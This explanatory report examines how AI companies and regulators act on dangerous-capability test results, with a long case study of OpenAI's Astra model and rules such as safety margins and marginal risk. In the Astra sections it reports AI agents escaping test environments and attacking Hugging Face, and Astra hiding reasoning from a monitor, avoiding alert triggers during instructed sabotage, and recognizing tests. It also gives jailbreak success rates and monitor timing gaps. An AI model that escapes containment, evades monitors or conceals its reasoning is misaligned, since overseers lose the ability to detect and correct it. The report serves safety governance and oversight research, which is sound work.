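The method still requires a forecast of how much a model will improve between tests, a kind of prediction Anthropic couldn't make with confidence. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions refer only to regular testing, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company keeps to its schedule.

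Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers more internal use than the earlier versions. If a model could greatly accelerate AI research, the company now intends to review the safety of both releasing it and using it widely in-house. The framework therefore wouldn't necessarily require such a review for a hacking model that only a few researchers used.

### Elicitation and margins in European law

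The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet the law's requirements another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by a model that performs below its ability. Methods can include more computing power during tests, better scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically achieve. They must also match the model's expected use, including the tools and scaffolds of products the company plans to build with it.

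The code therefore sets two minimum standards for a test setup. The setup must be at least as capable as what attackers could easily make from the product, and at least as capable as the product the company is about to launch, even if most criminals would use something simpler. The code is less specific about a result like the invented assistant's 64%, which comes from a stronger setup than either attackers or customers would have.

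When a signatory to the code decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for abilities that might improve after the assessment, for under-elicitation, and for safeguards that people might get around. The code doesn't say how large this margin should be. Under this provision, a score just above a threshold would still be relevant even if it came from an unusually strong configuration.

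OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the code and California's law. The framework promises "appropriate safety margins", which ailabwatch had found missing from the Preparedness Framework, but again gives no size for them. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If OpenAI listed the release of a better public scaffold as one of those conditions, outsiders' work would become a much clearer reason to retest.

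OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the newer document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But its upper capability tiers in biology and cybersecurity closely resemble the framework's High and Critical levels, so the lower threshold may not change how OpenAI treats most test results.

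The code also requires OpenAI to keep its reports up to date. OpenAI decides every six months whether to revise the report on its most capable models. It will act sooner if it has good reason to think its earlier judgement no longer holds, for example because further training has changed a model's abilities, a new integration has raised the risk or a serious incident has occurred. It won't consider a six-month update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. It may run lighter tests in between. If the weights stay the same but a new scaffold makes the model more useful to an attacker, OpenAI would have to decide whether that counts as a material change.

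### Does the AI Act cover research?

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first major cases may concern models that escaped during testing. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

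The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. OpenAI's strongest example for that argument would be the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because the company never intended to sell it.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. An accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission would have a stronger argument if the model was already on the market, or if the incident revealed a danger in a model the company later sold.

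Companies that sign the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including at points during its development, which gives the Commission a reason to ask how they tested a model before release. This commitment doesn't settle whether the Commission can punish a company for harm done by a model that never reached the market.

### California's rules on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, deals with internal use more directly. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

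The framework must describe how the company manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use one extensively internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and all of these duties apply even if it keeps a model private.

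OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. California's law includes circumventing oversight as one example of the dangers of internal use, so OpenAI's coverage of internal models looks narrower than the law's. The company's Preparedness Framework may cover some of the difference.

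SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't specify which scaffold to use in a test or how large a margin to keep. A company that promises to test with the best available scaffolds could therefore face a penalty if it doesn't, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing is at less risk of one, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

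The law also covers some incidents during testing. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident count only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has come about. Deception also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in that sense.

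Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals that would let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones.

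## How OpenAI handled the warning signs in Astra

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical under its Preparedness Framework, in this case for cybersecurity. The company announced on August 7, 2026, that the model might have reached that level, and released it 27 days later.

### From the first alarm to the release

After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It said so publicly the next day, while testing continued. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

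OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing down one of its models because of hacking risks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks |
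| August 7 | Said it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused Astra work that fell short of the new security rules |
| August 18 | Described its new isolation and monitoring rules, with its largest training run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Said Astra met the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

The two-week training pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face attack, not to Astra's test results. OpenAI says it used the time to secure its research systems, and Fortune (2026) gives the same reason. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer, but those were for future versions of Astra.

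Astra's test results led to a different set of restrictions. From August 7, all work on the model had to meet OpenAI's strictest security rules. All code written by a model must run in a strongly isolated environment. OpenAI also designed its networks so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads still didn't meet these rules and remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

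The monitoring system uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token, and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert, so an agent could continue for about an hour after detection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to spread from one server to several groups of machines, so an hour might have been fast enough if the system had detected the attack.

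The framework's rule about halting development of a Critical model didn't stop all work on Astra. OpenAI listed its new controls the day it raised the alarm and paused only work that didn't meet them, so some training and testing continued throughout August.

### The tests behind the rating

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

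OpenAI's own experts tested the first ability on widely used software, including a browser and an operating system kernel, the core program that controls the machine. Astra ran in the standard Codex scaffold at Ultra, a high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts gave it a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

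Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build they had tested lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, the version people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker could use that exploit only if they already had some access to the computer.

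The results are impressive, but OpenAI describes only two targets and doesn't say how often Astra failed on others. It is withholding the products' names to protect systems that may still have the flaws. That is a good reason, but without the names, outsiders can't check how well defended the targets were.

As an outside check, Irregular ran Astra on its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

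| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (attacks on real software and hardware) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks, solved at least once) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench (escaping or breaking software like OpenAI's own) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
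| SEC-bench Pro (finding known flaws in browser components) | 85.4% | 79.1% |

Astra's lead is small on SEC-bench Pro, which uses already discovered flaws. It is much larger on Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Sandbox Bench has only 22 challenges, but the result suggests Astra improved most at the kind of work the Critical threshold describes.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence because Astra may have remembered some of the flaws in the test. ExploitBench asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra's success rate was 31.5%, and it also found and used two zero-days.

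Memory probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 100% to 31.5%. ExploitBench combines a model's results from five attempts and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. The new test measures how often the model ran its own code on the target, which is harder. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, scored only 5.5%.

The published evidence doesn't clearly satisfy the Critical definition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. Irregular's results suggest Astra didn't meet it, although Irregular tested without internet access and may have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened." OpenAI may have stronger evidence that would be unsafe to publish, or it may have interpreted its own definition cautiously. Whether Astra met the definition made little practical difference in September, because OpenAI had required its strictest controls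 for Astra since August 7, when it had concluded only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

### The tested model and the released one

The expert tests used little that only OpenAI could provide, since the experts used the standard scaffold from Codex, a public product. A customer with enough money and patience might be able to build a similar setup, so the main difference between the tests and the product is how much hacking help the safeguards allow.

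| | OpenAI's expert tests | Astra for ordinary customers | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | OpenAI's security experts | Customers of ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Vetted security teams and individuals |
| Human guidance | A goal, but no expert advice | As much as the user can give | As much as the user can give |
| Exploit writing | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Completed 2.4% of tasks | Completed 92% of tasks |

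The percentages come from OpenAI's separate Daybreak Blue comparison and mostly reflect what the model is allowed to do. OpenAI's published benchmark results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, and the company doesn't say which safeguards were active in the expert tests.

The benchmark results are a fairly direct guide to the product that approved defenders use. For everyone else, they show what an attacker might gain by getting past the safeguards or into an approved account.

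The expert tests may understate that danger. OpenAI notes that researchers who use agents to find flaws normally suggest ideas and steer the agent away from dead ends, but the experts in its tests weren't allowed to. A skilled attacker who got past Astra's safeguards could give that help and might succeed faster.

### Safeguards at launch

OpenAI designed the safeguards to prevent people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems and to prevent Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody had requested. The worst cases OpenAI considered included an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software and a breach of the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

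The first safeguard is the model's own refusals. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the biology attacks, the comparison favors Astra because the prompts targeted earlier models. OpenAI ran the test without the product's classifiers, so fewer of the prompts would probably get past the complete system.

The remaining 8.5% still matters because attackers can try more than once. Someone who picked ten prompts at random from the set would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals (1 − 0.915¹⁰) and would almost certainly succeed against Sol.

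Astra wasn't consistently safer than Sol on OpenAI's broader tests of hacking requests. Its average safety score on production chats was 0.970 out of 1, slightly below Sol's 0.983. In the more realistic of two sets of agent tasks, Astra scored higher, at 0.997 to Sol's 0.985. Astra improved most clearly at resisting deliberate tricks.

The next safeguard is a pair of monitors outside the main model. A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a second model reviews them and blocks high-risk answers. For users outside the trusted access program, the system also restricts both large-scale searches for software flaws and attacks that chain several exploits. These restrictions cover much of what Astra did in the expert tests. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can make Astra refuse most hacking requests that could serve either attack or defense.

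Another monitor checks whether Astra is exceeding its instructions. It reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can happen before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent without approving each step. The monitor also can't automatically pause some API requests, because they lack the identifiers it needs to connect them into one task.

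OpenAI used about 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks of Astra's safeguards, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. AISI tested Astra's behavior and how easily people could monitor it, but the system card gives no jailbreak results from AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. Without comparable AISI jailbreak results for both models, it is hard to know how much of Astra's improvement would hold up against AISI's methods.

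### What the safeguards cost users

OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They could slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

OpenAI also released Astra in stages. Organizations in the Daybreak program received it first, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even the first organizations started with the full cybersecurity safeguards, while a small group of testers tried more advanced security work. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered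 release frustrated users and that chief executive Sam Altman apologized and promised broader access soon.

Defenders without approved access lose a lot because standard Astra rarely completes proof-of-concept exploits. Security teams write these to find out which flaws are real and which to fix first. A small company's security team may have to wait for approval, while an attacker may find a jailbreak or use another model.

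SecureBio measured a similar tradeoff in biology. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI gives no comparable false-alarm rate for the monitor that watches for unauthorized actions.

### A model that is harder to monitor

Astra's tests also produced a warning about monitoring. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and the company acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's.

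Astra can also control its reasoning much better than Sol can. When OpenAI told the models to reason in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. Astra also needs less written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing out any steps, Astra can solve math problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its estimate too high.

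In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack its honeypot, the planted target from its earlier tests. When the instructions also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none, although nobody had told it to evade the monitor. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

Being able to see Astra's actions doesn't always solve the problem. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage simulated versions of the company's own systems, the model sometimes avoided setting off the highest-priority alert, which summons the security team. The 30-minute pause rule depends on that alert. Astra was following instructions here, as it was in the sandbagging test.

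OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that the model was less likely than Sol to break restrictions. But Astra often recognizes tests, so that evidence is less reassuring. If a model is harder to monitor, a developer needs better evidence that it will behave well when unobserved, and that evidence is also harder to get.

Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI would hold back further scaling if its ability to monitor models fell below a certain level, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. OpenAI hasn't specified that level. It had a written threshold for hacking that required certain precautions, but no such threshold for monitoring. It responded to the warning signs about monitoring mainly with more research, though it also has no current plans to offer a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

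### What the warning changed

The hacking results affected which safeguards OpenAI used. On September 22, it released GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, both from the same family as Astra. It rated them High and gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. Astra launched with stronger safeguards because OpenAI had judged it more dangerous.

But the results didn't stop the release, because the framework lets OpenAI release a model once it decides the safeguards are adequate. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. Only a summary of that report is public. OpenAI hasn't said which safeguard results would have led it to withhold Astra. It also hasn't said when it would have released the model if the August tests had gone differently, so the length of the delay is unclear.

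Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said market pressure would affect how long such efforts last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported both views, noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

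The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asked whether OpenAI had acted in time, since its agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August announcement. The warning came early enough for customers, because nobody outside the company was using Astra yet, but it was late for outsiders exposed to OpenAI's internal testing. Other OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, and the company introduced some of its most important protections only after that break-in.

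Tests run before launch can't show whether Astra's safeguards have worked since. OpenAI updated the system card three times in September, and its change log lists clarifications, corrected health scores and appendices on new products, but no data on how the safeguards performed with customers. The most useful figures would be the number of working jailbreaks found since launch and how often the monitors have stopped real attacks compared with legitimate work.

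## Rules for deciding how much a signal counts

OpenAI acted on Astra's hacking results before it was sure what they meant, and then released the model with stronger safeguards. Another company might have waited for proof, or not released the model. Companies, regulators and researchers have used or proposed several rules for turning a test result into a decision, and a result that counts as a warning under one rule can count for nothing under another.

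The invented assistant solved 20% of its hacking tasks as shipped, 50% with what a skilled user could assemble, and 64% with everything its developer could add. Only the last score is above its company's danger threshold of 60%.

### Counting only the shipped product

The simplest rule is to count only the deployed configuration. Under this rule, the assistant's company would do nothing, because 20% is far below the threshold. Safety frameworks rarely endorse this rule, but some developers have come close to it in their publications. Bowen and colleagues found that Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 reported only tests with safeguards in place.

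A company can measure its own product directly, without guessing who might attack it or what tools they would have. The rule also suits tests of tendencies when the question is how the product behaves in everyday use.

The rule works badly for abilities, because products change. A company could promise to retest before it adds a tool or feature, but it can't promise this for changes made by outsiders, who may use a new jailbreak or scaffold for weeks before the company hears of it.

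Bowen and colleagues would publish both the product's result and the result without safeguards. In their chemistry example, they used the two results to advise stronger safeguards for GPT-4o, secure weights for o1, and possibly broader access for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored low on both.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes making companies disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) instead normally requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to the most capable model version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

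### Counting the strongest result

At the other extreme, a company could count the highest score anyone obtains. The assistant's 64% would then set off an alarm. METR's guidelines tend toward this rule because users may add to the model after release.

The score then depends on how much effort the developer puts into elicitation. Suppose two companies build identical assistants. One spends two months on elicitation and reaches 64%, while the other stops after a week at 55%. Only the more careful company has to act, which gives developers an incentive to test less. A legal minimum for elicitation, like the one in the European code, removes part of that incentive.

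A developer also can't know that it has found a model's maximum capability, which Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call "increasingly elusive" in *Position*. They note that extra computing power, better scaffolds and special assets, such as restricted data, can all add to what an existing model can do.

A good scaffold may take skill to build, but anyone can copy it once the method is public, so the developer's advantage may not last. Special assets, however, can put someone ahead of the developer from the start. A government with a classified list of undisclosed software flaws might get more than 64% out of the assistant, and the developer would have no way to test for that.

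This rule ignores how likely anyone is to reproduce the result, which is a fair criticism except in the case of the company's own laboratory, where the 64% configuration already runs.

### Testing what an attacker could build

Access-matched testing falls between these extremes. OpenAI's framework and the European code both contain versions of it. Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A skilled user could get a result of 50% from the assistant today, so the company wouldn't act.

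How much a test result should count depends heavily on which attacker the company has in mind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts a misuse attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. A well-funded criminal group would get further than this novice, so a company that chose its attacker after seeing the scores could pick whichever one led to the conclusion it wanted.

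The company should therefore name the attackers before it tests. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly points out that under the European code, companies decide how much risk to accept but have to define their risk levels in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release.

Even with a well-chosen attacker, a test score applies only to the date of the test. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may not be able to anticipate everything that later users will draw out of a system. A company that retests every six months therefore needs some allowance for what users may draw out between tests.

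### Leaving room for improvement

A safety margin provides that allowance. The European code requires one, and Redwood Research recommends one when elicitation is imprecise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that thresholds need margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. None of the three specifies how large the margin should be. A framework document hosted by METR (2025) sensibly ties the margin to the level of uncertainty, but still leaves the company to work out a number.

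One way to find it is to multiply the expected monthly improvement by the time between tests. Suppose better elicitation adds 2 points a month to what a skilled user can get out of the assistant, and the company retests every six months:

margin = 2 points × 6 months = 12 points

alarm line = 60% − 12 points = 48%

Skilled users reach 50%, which is above the alarm line, so the company should act now. If it waited, skilled users would reach 60% after five months, a month before the next test. The shipped product's 20% is below the alarm line even with the margin added.

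The result depends on the growth rate, since a score of 50% sets off the alarm only if elicitation adds more than about 1.7 points a month. The company can also shrink the margin by testing more often. Testing every four months would reduce the margin to 8 points and raise the alarm line to 52%, so the company could wait for the next result.

The developer also needs time to respond. In their example, Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer takes one month to fix a deployment after noticing that the risk is rising, and they require the developer's forecast to cover that month. Adding a month to the assistant's schedule would widen the margin to 14 points and lower the alarm line to 46%.

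Chance also affects the score. If the test has 100 tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 60%. The assistant is only two points above the alarm line, so another run could easily put it below. A company shouldn't respond very differently to scores of 47% and 50%.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show that early warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does, and that the two might arrive together. A margin that assumes steady growth gives little protection against a new scaffold that adds 15 points in a week. The company can retest whenever such a scaffold appears, as well as on a schedule. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are more promising for gains from extra computing, which follow fairly regular trends, than for gains from scaffolds.

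The European code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties a margin should cover. A company that kept its old forecasts could therefore check how far users had exceeded them and enlarge the next margin accordingly.

Adding the full margin to the strongest result would probably count some of the same improvement twice. If skilled users' scores rose by 2 points a month, they would reach the developer's 64% in seven months, so the developer's score may already reflect gains those users have yet to make.

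### Acting when danger can't be ruled out

Under the rules so far, a company acts only after a score reaches a threshold. OpenAI reversed this burden of proof with Astra, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Each company strengthened its safeguards because it couldn't rule out that its model had crossed a threshold.

This approach fits the way researchers write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines an inability argument, in which the developer claims that a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, and supports this by showing that the system hasn't crossed certain red lines. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that such arguments stop working once a model reaches a capability threshold, and that the developer must then add safeguards.

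The assistant's company would struggle to argue that the assistant lacks the dangerous capability, so it would have to act. The confidence interval for skilled users already extends to about 60%, and the developer's own setup has passed that level.

The strictest version is Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want those assumptions to hold with very high probability. As models improve, nearly all of them might fail this standard, and a failure would then give little information about which model is most dangerous.

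How serious that is depends on the response. Companies could still release products under a standing requirement for strong safeguards, though it would be expensive. A standing ban would stop development, which some supporters would accept until the science of testing improves.

Companies that use a milder version should at least state how likely it must be that a model is over the threshold before they act. Acting on a 1% chance is a very different policy from acting on a 20% chance. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and all of them got less than 25% of the available marks for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The frameworks' thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable."

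The first five rules give these results for the assistant:

| Rule | Score considered | Line | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed configuration only | 20% | 60% | No |
| Access-matched testing | 50% | 60% | No |
| Access-matched testing with a 12-point margin | 50% | 48% | Yes |
| Strongest elicitation | 64% | 60% | Yes |
| Act unless danger can be ruled out | 50%, with an interval of about 40 to 60% | 60% | Yes, narrowly |

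### Weighing expected harm

To decide what to do after an alarm, a company also needs some idea of how likely harm is, how bad it would be and how much each response would help.

Other industries set explicit limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries have a similar range between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

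For the assistant, suppose attackers could gain the dangerous capability within a year in any of three ways. There is a 10% chance that the safeguards fail for a lasting period, a 30% chance that someone adds a tool that makes up the missing capability, and a 2% chance that thieves steal the weights. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

chance of exposure = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.98 ≈ 38%

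These numbers and those that follow are illustrative. The calculation assumes that each event would be enough by itself, but a safeguard failure might give attackers only the 50% configuration, and they would still have to do the rest of the work.

Assuming that the three events are independent has a limited effect on the estimated chance of at least one happening. That chance could fall as low as 30% if the same weakness tended to cause all three, and would be 42% if they never happened together. However, several failures at once might do more damage than one.

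A response is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it costs:

chance of exposure × harm × share averted > cost

Harm here means the average loss if exposure happens, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses the model. It must be in the same unit as the cost, such as millions of dollars. The company is considering two responses. Reviewing every new tool before connecting it to the assistant averts half of the harm and costs 5. Withholding the release averts 95% and costs 40.

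| Response | Harm if exposed | Expected harm averted | Cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool review | 100 | 19.1 | 5 | Yes |
| Withholding release | 100 | 36.3 | 40 | No |
| Tool review | 200 | 38.3 | 5 | Yes |
| Withholding release | 200 | 72.7 | 40 | Yes |

Withholding passes the test at a harm of 200, but the review gains slightly more after costs (33.3 versus 32.7). If the company can choose only one, withholding is the better option when the harm is above about 203.

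The case for withholding is also sensitive to the harm estimate. Withholding becomes worthwhile at a harm of about 110, so an estimate of 100 that is 10% too low would reverse the answer. Estimates of the harm from a major cyberattack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The case for the tool review is much less sensitive, since at a harm of 100 the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%.

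Nobody can estimate most of these inputs well. The harm is probably the hardest to estimate, because there are few past cases and the worst outcomes would be unlike any of them. The chance of theft depends on attackers the company may know nothing about. Red teams can measure how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards, but converting that time into a yearly chance of failure requires guessing how many people will try.

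The company knows more about tools because it decides which ones to add to its product. It can also check whether the review could plausibly avert half of the harm. To do that, if all three routes are equally harmful, the review would have to cut the chance of a dangerous tool from 30% to about 8%. That is implausible if most of the worrying tools come from outside developers, who won't submit them for review.

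Clymer and colleagues suggest a more detailed method for estimating misuse risk. The developer first estimates the risk without the assistant, based on how long people would be willing to work on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed. It then repeats the estimate for people using the assistant without safeguards. Finally, it adds the time a red team needed to get past the safeguards. If evading them takes more time than the assistant saves, most attackers gain nothing by using it.

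*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases its starting estimates on historical rates, case studies and expert review. Its researchers tested a cybersecurity reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. A company could plant similar errors to check whether its own reviewers scrutinize the numbers.

Koessler and colleagues don't think risk estimates are reliable enough to decide a release. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about attackers, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to underestimate the risk. They recommend using the estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one consideration among several. To make manipulation harder, a company could ask different experts about different steps of an attack, so that no one person controls the overall estimate.

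They also warn that companies that consider only whether a model could cause great harm, and not how likely that harm is, may set their thresholds too strictly, because many attackers will lack access to the model and society may improve its defenses. Rough expected-harm estimates are still useful for comparing responses, provided the company checks whether large changes in the inputs would change its choice.

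### Counting only what rivals don't already offer

Some companies would count only marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in some baseline situation without it. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can each do with and without the model. If skilled attackers can already solve 47% of the hacking tasks with a free model and the assistant raises that to 50%, it adds only 3 percentage points for them.

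The choice of baseline can decide how much a test result counts. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline from before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. This comparison has some merit, because strict safeguards on one model accomplish little if an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without them. Similarly, the European code doesn't require companies to protect a model from theft if anybody can download a more capable one.

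For misuse, though, the argument holds only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The company would also have to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and it already has trouble measuring its own.

The argument is weaker still for accidents and loss of control. A faulty product causes more accidents as more people use it, whatever competitors are selling. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

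Small increases can also add up. Suppose every company ignores an increase of less than 5 points over the best available tool. Four releases that each add 4 points would then take skilled attackers from 47% to 63%, past the danger threshold, and no company would raise an alarm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk in this way. A company can prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with current rivals.

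Koessler and colleagues add that companies should state marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn against counting models that rivals are expected to release but haven't yet, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

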